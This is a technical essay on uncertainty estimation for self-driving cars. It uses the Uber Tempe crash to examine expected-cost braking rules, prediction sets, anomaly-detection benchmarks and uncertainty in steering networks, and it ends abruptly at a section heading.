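Uber's design depended on the operator whenever the software reached its limits. She was streaming a television programme on her phone, and had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. Her last long glance lasted from about six seconds to about one second before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start braking. When police re-enacted the scene at night, an officer driving the same car slowly could see a person in similar dark clothes from 637 feet (194 m).

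The software gave the operator no warning when it first failed to identify the object, or when it began to hold back the brakes. An alert at 5.2 seconds, when the label first changed to "other", would have left her about three seconds to look up, understand the danger and brake. But a car that sounded an alert for every change of label might do so often enough that operators would learn to ignore it.

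The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. It attributed these three failings to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. The NTSB found that Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed, as did the woman's crossing, which drugs may have affected.

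These findings limit what better uncertainty estimates could have achieved at Uber. A company that doesn't watch its recordings may not use its uncertainty estimates either. But people monitor reliable automation poorly even in well-run organisations, so it still matters whether the car can respond to an unknown object by itself.

### Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost

Uber's software picked one label and then planned as if that label were certain. Under McAllister and colleagues' proposal, it would have passed on every plausible label with its probability, and the planner could have chosen the action with the lowest expected cost:

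expected cost(action) = Σ p(label) × cost(action, if that label is correct)

This rule gave the threshold for slowing down in the earlier example of an oncoming car at a junction. If braking carries a penalty of 10 and would reliably prevent a collision with a penalty of 1,000, the car should brake whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 10 / 1,000, or 1%.

In an invented version of the Tempe crash, the software gives the object ahead these probabilities:

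| Label | Probability | Chance of moving into the car's path | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Vehicle | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Bicycle | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Pedestrian | 5% | 40% | 2% |

The three zeros follow Uber's assumptions that unknown objects stay still and that vehicles and bicycles keep to their lane. The chance of a collision is still 2%. The expected cost of driving on is 2% of 1,000, or 20, against 10 for braking, so the car brakes. If the software keeps only the most likely label, "other", the chance of a collision becomes zero. Driving on then has an expected cost of zero, even if a collision is assigned a cost of a million instead of a thousand. A more realistic 5% chance that an unknown object moves into the car's path would add 2.5 percentage points to the chance of a collision and strengthen the case for braking.

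The rule needs good estimates of small probabilities. As in the junction example, the car keeps driving if the estimate is too low, and here a probability of 2% for "pedestrian" instead of 5% would be low enough. Softmax estimates such small probabilities poorly, and checking their calibration takes a great many examples. Better uncertainty estimates could help with this.

It also produces many false alarms. In situations with a 1% chance of collision, the braking is needless 99 times out of 100. Uber had reason to worry about needless braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, not counting the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not report how many of these followed unnecessary braking.

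However, a false alarm does less harm if the car brakes early and gently. If slowing gently carries a penalty of 1 instead of 10, it is worth doing at a collision risk of just 0.1%, provided it still leaves enough room to stop. Uber's software did not act on the uncertainty while gentle braking would have been enough, and later the only options left were an emergency stop or a collision.

### Obstacles without classes

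Another remedy, which needs no estimate of uncertainty, is to treat every solid object as an obstacle and track its movement continuously, whatever its label. In Tempe, a few successive positions would have shown an object moving steadily across the road towards the car's lane. The software could have predicted a collision from these positions without knowing whether the object was a pedestrian or a bicycle.

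Uber adopted part of this remedy after the crash. Its updated software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere, and no longer delayed emergency braking. The company also raised the limit on jerk from 5 to 20 m/s³ and left Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But it also labelled the woman correctly from 88 m away, so the simulation does not show whether keeping the earlier positions would have helped if the label had been wrong. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

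Continuous tracking is the simpler and more direct solution to the failure in Tempe. It is less useful when an object has not moved yet, such as a child standing at the kerb, because most of the information about what may happen next is then in the label. It also cannot distinguish an empty cardboard box from a concrete block, so the car has to avoid both.

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that such caution can slow a car down or make it fail to complete its route. In the CARLA simulator, one of the comparison systems treated every object it could not identify as an obstacle. On a route of about 110 m, its successful runs took an average of 42.5 seconds with no unknown objects, 48.1 seconds with one and 55.4 seconds with two. The paper's proposed system took 43.0, 44.9 and 45.4 seconds. At a simulated crossroads with an unidentified doghouse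 and an unidentified moving truck, the cautious system failed every time because its planner could not find a usable path between them.

The success rates in this study do not separate getting stuck from running someone over. These are different kinds of failure, since a stuck car is a nuisance and only sometimes a hazard. The rates also come from a single planner, which served as the baseline for a rival method, so they do not show that avoiding every unknown object is impractical in general.

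### Uncertainty that would change the plan

Chen and colleagues' own system, SIGMA, is based on the observation that much uncertainty does not affect what the car should do. If an unidentified object is far from the road, the best path is the same whatever the object turns out to be. SIGMA therefore tries to calculate whether resolving an uncertainty would improve the plan before taking time to resolve it.

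A network in the car first flags any detection with a confidence below 0.8 as possibly unknown. SIGMA then generates several versions of the scene, shifting each object within the margin of error of its estimated position, and runs the planner on each version. The planner gives every path a cost, which rises with departures from the intended route and with abrupt control movements. The result is the expected planning gain:

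gain = average of (cost of the cautious plan − cost of the plan for that version) / cost of the cautious plan

Suppose the cautious plan scores 100, where lower is better. If every version of the scene also gives 100, the gain is zero and the car carries on. If half the versions give 60 and the others 100, the gain is 20%. SIGMA then subtracts an allowance for the effort and delay of asking for help. If the remainder is large enough and an answer can arrive before the car reaches the object, SIGMA sends the image to a remote computer running a large vision-language model. This network, which processes both pictures and text, recommends keeping the lane or moving left or right, but the car's planner still controls the steering and speed.

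On a simulated road with four unknown objects, SIGMA sent two queries and finished in 22.4 seconds, while a system that asked at fixed intervals sent four and took 24.1 seconds. With two unknown objects in randomly varied scenes, SIGMA's success rate was more than 6% higher than the next best system's. At the crossroads, it overtook the slow truck and finished in 17.3 seconds, compared with 23.4 for the fixed-interval system. However, the initial flag caught only 61% of the unknown objects in the test images. Detecting such objects while limiting false alarms is a separate problem from deciding what to do about them.

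Adding SIGMA to Uber's software would not have worked. The formula measures how much a plan's penalty could fall, so it depends on the car's default plan already being cautious. Uber's default was to drive on. Suppose driving past a stationary object carries a penalty of 20 and braking for a pedestrian carries a penalty of 30. Learning that the object is a pedestrian then gives a gain of (20 − 30) / 20 = −50%, and the system sends no query. SIGMA also varies only the positions of objects in its alternative scenes, whereas Uber's software in Tempe misjudged what the object was and where it was going. Chen and colleagues leave uncertainty about other road users' intentions to future work.

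The underlying idea still applies to the crash, where the uncertainty mattered because the plausible labels called for different actions. The car did not need to respond to a vehicle travelling in the left lane, but it needed to brake for a person walking out of that lane. A test for such cases would have to count the harm a wrong label could cause as well as the time a right one could save.

### Decisions from a set of possible labels

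The expected-cost rule requires a probability for every label, and those probabilities may be wrong. Conformal prediction uses a separate set of labelled examples to turn the network's output into a list of possible labels, called a prediction set, which contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This guarantee holds even if the network's probabilities are inaccurate, but only on average over many inputs, and only if new inputs come from the same source as the examples.

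A car could then choose the action whose worst outcome within the set is least bad. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, show that this can be dangerous when the remaining 5% includes a disaster. They derive the highest expected cost that an action can have if the set is wrong with a probability of at most α:

worst expected cost = worst cost inside the set + α × (worst cost outside the set − worst cost inside the set)

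The second term applies only if the worst cost outside the set is the larger one. The best action is the one with the lowest total.

Suppose the set for the object in Tempe is "vehicle" or "bicycle", both assumed to stay in the left lane, α is 5%, and the costs are the same as above. If the object is in the set, driving on costs 0 and braking costs 10, so a rule based only on the set would have the car drive on. Wang and Dobriban's rule adds 5% of 1,000 to the cost of driving on, for the possibility of a pedestrian. Driving on then costs 50 and braking still costs 10, so the car brakes.

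However, the rule assumes the worst about everything outside the set. With the same numbers, the car would also brake for a parked van, because the van's set also leaves out "pedestrian". To drive normally, the car would need an α below 1%, but a lower α makes the sets larger, so more of them would include "pedestrian" and make the car brake anyway. A more accurate network would reduce the problem by producing smaller sets.

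Wang and Dobriban tested their method on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four possible responses, such as antibiotics or further tests. They compared it with an earlier method that considers only the worst case inside the set. With moderate penalties, their method made fewer critical mistakes, meaning the worst possible choice for a given diagnosis, but had a slightly higher average penalty. They then multiplied the penalties for severe mistakes by ten. As they allowed the sets to be wrong more often, the earlier method's average penalty rose sharply, while their method's stayed stable and it made almost no critical mistakes.

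They also ran a "toy" driving experiment using street images from the public BDD100K collection. A standard object detector estimated whether a person or vehicle was close ahead, whether a vehicle was close on the left, and whether one was close on the right, which gives eight possible situations. The method then chose an action. It made fewer critical mistakes than the earlier method in the hazardous situations, at a similar or lower average cost. Applying the new rule to prediction sets from other methods also reduced costs once the permitted error rate reached about 3%.

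This supports the rule for situations that are on the list and resemble the calibration examples. The guarantee does not cover an object unlike any of those examples, so the true label could be missing from the set far more often than α allows. The test also used separate still images, with no movement to predict and no label that changed from one moment to the next.

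## Can a network flag unfamiliar objects in a road scene?

Researchers can measure a network's uncertainty on stored images because they know which objects the network has never learned, though nobody can now measure what that uncertainty would have been in the seconds before either crash. Kendall and Gal measured uncertainty on stored images in 2017, in the study that opens with the Williston crash.

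### A street network tested indoors

Their task was semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class such as road, car or pavement to every pixel of an image. They used CamVid, which has 367 training images and 233 test images of street scenes by day and at dusk, labelled with 11 classes. They estimated epistemic uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, passing each image through a DenseNet network 50 times.

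The usual measure of accuracy in segmentation is intersection over union (IoU). For the class "road", it divides the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotator marked as road by the number that at least one of them marked as road. If each marked 100 pixels and 80 of those are the same, the IoU is 80 / 120, or 67%. The final score is the average over all classes.

DenseNet scored 67.1% on its own, 67.2% with the epistemic estimate, 67.4% with learned aleatoric uncertainty, and 67.5% with both. The epistemic estimate barely improved accuracy, but its main purpose is to show where the input differs from the training data. In one example the network failed to mark a footpath, and the epistemic uncertainty was high there while the aleatoric uncertainty was not.

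Kendall and Gal then tested the street network on indoor photographs from another collection, NYUv2. They also trained it on smaller parts of CamVid for comparison.

| Training images | Test images | IoU | Aleatoric uncertainty (entropy) | Epistemic uncertainty (variance × 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of CamVid | Streets | 57.2% | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half of CamVid | Streets | 62.9% | 0.156 | 1.66 |
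| All of CamVid | Streets | 67.5% | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter of CamVid | Indoor scenes | – | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All of CamVid | Indoor scenes | – | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The epistemic results support the paper's main claim. With the full training set, epistemic variance was almost nine times as high on indoor scenes as on street scenes. Variance on street scenes also fell as the training set grew.

Kendall and Gal state that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on images unlike the training set, yet here it more than doubles, from 0.111 to 0.264. Indoor scenes may be more ambiguous, or the two estimates may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly. The second explanation would fit another of their findings, that when they estimated each kind alone, both estimates ranked the pixels in much the same way.

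They repeated the test with a network that estimates the distance to each point in a scene, trained on a dataset called Make3D. This time aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly constant, as they had claimed it would. But a network trained on a quarter of Make3D had an average epistemic variance of 7.73 on familiar Make3D scenes, while one trained on the full dataset had an average of only 4.87 on unfamiliar indoor scenes. With a warning threshold of 6, the first network would flag the average familiar scene, while the second would miss the average unfamiliar one. Engineers would therefore have to set a new threshold each time they retrained a network.

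The extra training also lowered the depth network's uncertainty about indoor scenes, from 15.0 to 4.87, although all the added images came from Make3D. The published table has no error figures for the indoor scenes, so it is unclear whether the network became better at them or only more confident.

An indoor photograph is also an easy test, because the whole scene is unfamiliar to a network trained on street images. A mattress on a motorway may cover only a few hundred pixels of an otherwise ordinary image, and the average uncertainty over all the pixels does not show whether the network would flag the mattress.

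### Putting strange objects on the road

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) was the first public test of whether a network can flag unfamiliar objects in urban driving scenes. In the paper's example, a leading segmentation network labelled a tiger in a street scene "person" with high confidence.

Nobody knows the correct uncertainty for a pixel, so Fishyscapes instead tests whether the anomaly score a method gives each pixel is higher for objects outside the network's classes. The known classes come from Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street images from European cities.

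In one part of the benchmark, Blum and colleagues pasted objects such as cows, sofas and boats into 1,000 Cityscapes images. Another, Lost & Found, has 275 photographs of real hazards, most of them small, on side streets, industrial roads and car parks. A third uses pasted objects from the web, with a new selection every three months. The test images stay hidden from developers because a method trained to recognise the benchmark's own objects might still miss other unfamiliar ones.

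Two measures summarise the results. Both involve choosing a threshold and flagging every pixel whose anomaly score exceeds it:

- **Average precision (AP).** Precision is the share of flagged pixels that really belong to unfamiliar objects. AP averages it over all thresholds, from those that catch few of the unfamiliar pixels to those that catch all of them. Random scores give an AP equal to the share of unfamiliar pixels, which is 0.3% in the Lost & Found photographs.
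- **False-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95).** The threshold is set low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pixels. FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that the method then flags by mistake.

A method with a low FPR95 can still flag many ordinary pixels by mistake. Suppose 1,000 of an image's million pixels show a mattress, and the FPR95 is 1%. The method flags 950 mattress pixels and 9,990 ordinary ones, so fewer than one in eleven flagged pixels shows the mattress.

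*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) added more varied photographs. Its anomaly track has 100 images from the web, with 26 types of unfamiliar object anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle track has 327 images, including some at night and in snow, with 31 types of object on the road ahead, and the scoring ignores everything outside the road. The benchmark also scores methods on whole objects, because a method can score well on pixels by finding the large objects even if it misses the small ones.

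### How dropout and ensembles performed

On Fishyscapes, dropout detected unfamiliar objects better than softmax. Its average precision (AP) was 48.7% on the pasted objects, compared with 12.9% for softmax, and 9.8% on the real photographs, compared with 1.8%. But on the real photographs, detecting 95% of the hazard pixels with dropout would have meant also flagging 38.5% of the ordinary pixels (its FPR95).

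Dropout also required retraining, which lowered the network's IoU on ordinary Cityscapes images from 80.3% to 73.8%. *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which higher dropout rates improved calibration but worsened segmentation.

The results on SegmentMeIfYouCan were worse. In the last two columns, a real obstacle counts as found if the flagged area overlaps it by more than 25%, and a flagged region counts as false if 25% or less of it lies on a real obstacle.

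| Method | Anomaly track: AP / FPR95 | Obstacle track: AP / FPR95 | Obstacles found, of 388 | False regions in 327 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 28.0% / 72.0% | 15.7% / 16.6% | 133 | 1,494 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9% / 69.5% | 3.7% / 50.6% | 37 | 2,782 |
| Ensemble | 17.7% / 91.1% | 1.1% / 77.2% | 53 | 3,758 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5% / 15.0% | 85.1% / 0.8% | 252 | 151 |

On the obstacle track, dropout and the ensemble both did worse than the softmax output they were meant to improve on. Dropout found fewer than one obstacle in ten and produced more than eight false regions per image. The ensemble's result is surprising because ensembles performed best in Henne and colleagues' benchmark, but that benchmark measured errors in classifying whole images, while this one measures how well a method finds a small object in a large scene.

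The variety of roads may explain part of the failure. Chan and colleagues found that unfamiliar road surfaces caused errors in other methods that rely on the appearance of the Cityscapes images. A network trained without snowy roads should be uncertain about snow, but the benchmark counts every uncertain road pixel as a mistake. The low scores therefore do not prove that dropout and the ensemble estimated epistemic uncertainty badly, but they do show that a car could not use these estimates directly to detect obstacles, because it would also get warnings about the road itself.

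The most successful method in the table, maximised entropy, trains the network on additional images of objects outside the Cityscapes classes and rewards it for spreading its softmax probabilities evenly across the classes for those objects. It does not estimate epistemic uncertainty from a spread of weights. Its success may depend on how closely the additional objects resemble the ones a car later meets.

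Dropout can still be useful for other purposes, such as identifying a network's own errors. *U-SEG* (2026), a large study of uncertainty in segmentation, found that dropout and related methods, such as comparing the outputs for slightly altered copies of an image, give useful uncertainty estimates for this purpose under many but not all conditions.

### What the leading detectors measure

Scores on these benchmarks have risen sharply. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 93.1% and an FPR95 of 0.06% on the Lost & Found part of Fishyscapes. Some of the gain since 2019 must come from a different underlying network or different test images, because the AP for softmax also rose, from the 1.8% that Blum and colleagues measured to 40.3% in the *OoDDINO* comparison.

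*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) reports an AP of 95.5% and an FPR95 of 0.04% on the obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan. On the anomaly track, its detector has an AP of 95.9% and an FPR95 of 4.1%, slightly behind the older UNO, which scores 96.3% and 2.0%.

SAFe uses DINOv3, a large network that learned from images without human labels. DINOv3 turns each small patch of an image into a list of numbers, *z*, that describes it. From the Cityscapes images, SAFe learns which descriptions are common for each known class. It then calculates how common a new patch's description is overall:

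p(z) = Σ p(z | class) × p(class)

A low result means the patch does not resemble any known class, so SAFe gives it a high anomaly score. Unlike softmax probabilities, the terms in this sum can all be small at once.

SAFe then uses another large network, SAM3, to divide the image into segments, and averages the anomaly scores within each segment. SAM3 also locates the road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky, and SAFe lowers the scores there to the minimum for that image. This removes many false positives, but if SAM3 mistook a white trailer for sky, SAFe would delete any warning about the trailer.

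PixOOD, a related detector, compares each image patch with stored examples of the known classes and flags the patch if no class is a plausible match.

Neither SAFe nor PixOOD estimates epistemic uncertainty in the sense of disagreement between plausible settings of the weights. SAFe adds up three density estimates but does not measure how far they disagree. Delić and colleagues compare ten detectors on SegmentMeIfYouCan and describe only one, ULRE, as including an explicit uncertainty estimate of this general kind. ULRE is not among the best of the ten. Delić and colleagues also describe methods based on the network's prediction uncertainty as an early approach that others have overtaken.

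In 2021, Valdenegro-Toro urged that all computer-vision applications use only methods with calibrated epistemic uncertainty. The leading detectors do not follow this advice, although they address the same concern.

An anomaly score ranks pixels from ordinary to strange, but it is not a probability and does not indicate what the object might be. McAllister and colleagues' proposal requires a probability for each possible label, so an anomaly score is not enough for it. The score is enough for a simpler remedy, in which the planner treats every unfamiliar object on the road as an obstacle.

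### Confident errors on unfamiliar roads

Delić and colleagues also tested detectors on ISSU, a larger benchmark that includes its own training images. The table shows the FPR95 for unfamiliar objects. The ISSU results are from its "static" test images.

| Detector | SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | ISSU, after training on Cityscapes | ISSU, after training on ISSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 2.0% | 92.9% | 3.0% |
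| RbA | 4.6% | 80.7% | 3.9% |
| EAM | 4.1% | 95.4% | 4.2% |
| SAFe | 4.1% | 16.9% | 17.7% |

After training on Cityscapes, UNO had to flag 92.9% of the ordinary pixels in ISSU to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. It rated the remaining 5% of unfamiliar pixels as more normal than those flagged ordinary pixels, which is the kind of confident error that such a detector should catch.

Training on ISSU images brought UNO's rate down to 3.0%, so the change of surroundings was probably the main cause. But on the benchmark's other test set, called "temporal", UNO's rate stayed close to 90% even after this training. SAFe was much less affected by the change of surroundings, perhaps because DINOv3 had already been trained on a wide range of images. But SAFe's AP after Cityscapes training was only 32.1%, compared with 55.5% for UNO, so it was less precise overall.

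A good score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how a network will perform in a new city. Chan and colleagues warn that readers could mistake their benchmark for a safety guarantee, and say that it cannot certify a system for real roads.

Another problem is that many tests count only the pixels on or near the road. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) ran a version of PixOOD on the original Lost and Found photographs, from which the Fishyscapes part derives. When they counted only the road area, as is usual, its AP was 87.5% and its FPR95 was 1.8%. When they counted the whole image, the AP fell to 0.2% and the FPR95 rose to 70.5%.

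Incomplete labels may make the collapse look worse than it was. De Martino and colleagues describe the labels as complete, but Blum and colleagues say that the original collection marks only the hazards and the approximate area of the road. If so, the second test would count a false positive whenever PixOOD correctly flagged an unfamiliar object beside the road.

A car could also ignore everything outside the road, but it would have to find the road's edges itself, whereas the benchmark supplies them. A network that does not recognise a mattress on the road might leave it outside the area it marks as road, and the detector would then never check it.

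Counting objects instead of pixels also lowers the scores. SAFe's AP on the road-obstacle images falls from 95.5% for pixels to 41.7% for separate objects, or 66.7% if an outline only has to overlap the object by half. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) scores detectors with F1, which combines missed objects and false detections into one number:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false)

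Its own detector reaches 70.1% on the obstacle track and 48.7% on the anomaly track. For a car, missing an object matters more than outlining it badly, so some results that these object-level measures penalise might still be good enough for a planner.

Lidar can help when an object has little contrast in the camera image, but it does not solve the problem. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) combines lidar measurements with images from cameras around the car. On the Spotting the Unexpected benchmark, this raised AP from 27.5% to 35.7% and lowered FPR95 from 34.9% to 10.6%. But at 95% detection, the method selected 20.55 million lidar points across the validation set for checking.

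### Computing time

A warning also has to arrive in time. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds to process a 640 × 480 pixel image, and 50 dropout passes raised that to as much as 7.5 seconds. In the Tempe crash, only 5.6 seconds passed between the first detection and the impact. Kendall and Gal left a real-time method for future research.

In experiments on medical images, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found little benefit beyond 20 to 30 passes, but even 20 would take Kendall and Gal's network about 3 seconds. An ensemble of five networks took about four times as long as the dropout method. A faster option is to put dropout only in the last few layers, so that the computer runs the earlier layers once and repeats only the last ones.

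Evidential networks need a single pass. For each class, the network outputs an amount of evidence, which can be zero but not negative. With K classes, a common measure of uncertainty is

uncertainty = K / (total evidence + K)

With three classes and 27 units of evidence for "car", the uncertainty is 3 / 30, or 10%. With no evidence for any class, it is 3 / 3, or 100%. Softmax cannot distinguish these two cases. An evidential network still has to learn when to output little evidence, but ordinary training images contain no unfamiliar objects to learn from.

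An early relative of this method, which did train on pixels outside the known classes, had the highest AP on the real photographs in Fishyscapes, at 34.3%, but an FPR95 of 84.6% on the pasted objects. Blum and colleagues also found that training was often unstable. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that accuracy dropped drastically when one output branch produced both the labels and the evidence, and that giving the evidence its own branch solved the problem.

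Today's detectors differ greatly in speed. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds to process an image of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, and the steps that use SAM3 take up three-quarters of that time. De Martino and colleagues made PixOOD much faster by using a smaller version of its image network and moving all the calculations to the graphics processor. Their version exceeded their target of 25 images per second, processing 75 per second on a small computer of the kind that fits in a vehicle and 182 on a desktop graphics card.

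But they reached these speeds by shrinking the images to 640 pixels across. The AP of 87.5% came from images 2,048 pixels wide, and they give no result for the smaller size on the same road scenes. An obstacle 20 pixels wide in the original would be about 6 pixels wide in the shrunken image, less than half the width of the patches PixOOD examines. On railway scenes, shrinking the images from 1,792 to 640 pixels lowered the AP only from 43.6% to 39.5% for one version of the detector, but from 56.8% to 10.6% for another.

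### False alarms per hour

A false-positive pixel is not yet a false alarm, because a car can ignore isolated pixels and respond only to larger regions. But a car also processes a great many images. At 10 images per second, it processes 36,000 in an hour. If 1% of the images trigger an alarm by mistake, the result is

36,000 × 0.01 = 360 false alarms per hour

or one every ten seconds. If the car meets one dangerous unfamiliar object in ten hours of driving, it will have 3,600 false alarms for each real one.

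The benchmarks do not report the share of images with a false alarm, and FPR95 is a poor substitute because it does not show how wrongly flagged pixels are distributed across images. If the road covers 39% of a 2,048 × 1,024-pixel image, the average for ordinary pixels in the obstacle track, SAFe's FPR95 of 0.04% amounts to about 330 wrongly flagged pixels per image. These could form several small false obstacles in every image, or most could come from a few difficult images.

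The count of false regions is closer to what a car would encounter. Maximised entropy produced 151 in 327 images, which at 10 images per second would be more than four per second. Ordinary driving should produce fewer, because Chan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult scenes. A higher threshold would also reduce the count, but the method would then find fewer than the 252 obstacles it found in this test.

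A car can filter out many false alarms by responding only when three images in a row trigger an alarm. If the errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and a false alarm would occur about once every 28 hours. The filter would add a delay of 0.2 seconds, during which a car travelling at 20 m/s, the speed in Tempe, would move 4 m.

But consecutive images show nearly the same scene, so a shadow that causes a false detection in one image will probably cause another in the next. If each error lasts for ten images, the 360 false detections form 36 episodes per hour, and the three-image filter removes none of them. To have only one such episode in ten hours, the detector could be wrong on at most 10 of 360,000 images, or about 0.003%.

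## Networks that steer from camera images

A detector that flags a mattress gives the planner an object to avoid. An end-to-end network turns camera images directly into a steering angle or a path without listing objects, so a missed mattress would not show up as a missing object.

For a network that steers from camera images, researchers usually estimate epistemic uncertainty by checking whether different plausible settings of the weights would steer differently. If they would all steer the same way, the uncertainty is low, even when the scene contains something absent from the training data. This can avoid false alarms over things that should not change the steering, such as a strange sculpture beside the road. But the uncertainty is also low if every setting would steer straight into a mattress in the road, so the danger goes undetected.

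### Does uncertainty rise before a crash?

Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, tested this in Udacity's driving simulator. They adapted PilotNet, NVIDIA's steering network, and used 24,496 images with known steering angles, keeping a fifth for testing. The simulated car drove at about 15 mph.

One version of the network predicted the steering angle as a number, and the other chose among 200 classes, each a quarter of a degree wide, from 25 degrees left to 25 degrees right. The version with classes averaged zero to one crash per lap, compared with two for the other version. Both used Monte Carlo dropout with 128 passes per image, and a desktop computer kept up with the simulator's six images per second.

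For the numerical version, the uncertainty was the variance of the predicted angles. For the version with classes, Michelmore and colleagues compared three measures: total entropy, mutual information, and the share of passes that disagreed with the most common answer.

They first labelled 200 test images by hand. They marked a prediction as unsafe if travelling straight in the predicted direction for about three seconds would take the car off the road. They then calculated the probability that a random unsafe image had a higher uncertainty than a random safe one, which would be 0.5 for a useless measure. Variance reached only 0.64, while mutual information did best at 0.77.

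To choose a warning threshold, they plotted the share of unsafe images that each threshold would catch against the share of safe images it would flag. They wanted few misses, because a miss can end in a crash, and chose a mutual information of 0.612. This threshold caught 81% of the unsafe images and flagged 28% of the safe ones.

In a second test, the researchers let the car drive until it crashed, then checked the network's uncertainty one to six seconds before the crash. Uncertainty predicted crashes best three seconds ahead, when a threshold of 0.501 flagged 73% of the crashes and wrongly flagged 28% of the moments that led to normal driving. At 15 mph, a car covers about 20 m in three seconds, which would have been ample room to stop.

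Michelmore and colleagues also list the warning times for five crashes. Mutual information first crossed the threshold 3.5 to 7.5 seconds before impact and peaked 1.2 to 5.2 seconds before impact. The first crossings are weak evidence because, if 28% of normal moments exceed the threshold, many stretches of several seconds will contain a crossing whether or not a crash follows. The peaks are more informative, but a car can identify one only after the peak has passed.

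A car that slowed down at every warning would do so for more than a quarter of its normal driving. The true rates may be somewhat worse, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same data they used to evaluate it. Mutual information was somewhat predictive of crashes, but far too weakly for a car to brake based on it alone.

### Counting safe drives

Each steering command changes the next camera image, so an uncertainty value for one image does not show how the car will behave as it drives. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses the CARLA simulator to estimate two probabilities.

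The first, probabilistic safety, is the probability that the car stays safe for a whole drive in a given scenario. The simulator runs the drive many times, randomly varying conditions such as traffic and weather, while the network follows the same steering rule each time. The probability is estimated as the share of drives in which the car never leaves the safe region.

The other, decision confidence, applies to a single image while the car is driving:

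1. Draw one setting of the weights from the posterior.
2. Calculate the steering command it gives for the current image.
3. Check whether this is close to the command the car is about to carry out.
4. Repeat, and divide the number of close commands by the number of draws.

If half the weight settings steer the car left around an obstacle and half steer it right, the decision confidence is about 50% whichever way the car goes.

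In both cases each trial either succeeds or fails, like a coin toss, so a standard result called a Chernoff bound limits the error of the estimate. The number of trials must satisfy

n > ln(2 / γ) / (2θ²)

where θ is the largest acceptable error and γ is the chance that the actual error is larger. For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, both θ and γ are 0.05:

n > ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 ≈ 737.8

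so 738 drives are enough. If the car is safe in 700 of them, the estimate is 94.9%, and the true probability lies between 89.9% and 99.9% with at least 95% confidence. An error of 0.01 would require 18,445 drives. The formula is the same for any network and any road, and engineers can calculate the number before they start.

An error of 0.05 is large for a car, however, because a safety probability of 1.00 ± 0.05 is consistent with one failure in 20 drives. If all 738 drives were safe, a formula for that case would lower the limit to about one failure in 250. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million drives without a failure.

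The bound also covers only the error from running a limited number of trials, not differences between the simulator and real roads. If the simulator never puts a mattress on the road, for example, the result does not apply to mattresses. Decision confidence also depends on the posterior. If the approximation leaves out plausible weight settings, more draws will make the estimate more precise but will not correct the error caused by the omission.

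Michelmore and colleagues used decision confidence to control a car that started 40 m from a stationary vehicle. When confidence fell below 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted the operator, and below 0.6 it braked and prompted the operator to take over. It also slowed down when confidence was above 0.7 but mutual information exceeded 0.45. In unfamiliar conditions, these rules raised the probability of a safe drive from 0.00 to 0.90, each with an error of 0.05. In the conditions used for training, the probability was 1.00, and the car never stopped for operator help.

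This balance between crashes and false alarms is much better than in the Udacity test, but the result comes from one short road with one kind of obstacle. The method also sets its thresholds based on how uncertainty rose in earlier simulated drives, so a threshold chosen for an approach to a parked car may not suit a danger that nobody has simulated.

They also compared three approximations of the posterior on a roundabout, using networks trained only on drives in clear weather at noon. Variational inference, which fits a bell curve to each weight, kept the car within the safety boundaries with a probability of 0.91 across all weather tested. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws weight settings without assuming a shape for the posterior, reached 0.77. Monte Carlo dropout had a perfect score in the training weather but only 0.58 overall, because it failed badly in rain.

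Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the most exact of the three methods in theory, since it approaches the true posterior as the number of samples grows. But its steering varied so widely that the car left the boundaries more often than with variational inference. A more accurate posterior can therefore lead to worse driving, even if its wide spread is useful as a warning.

### Choosing a path that no network rates badly

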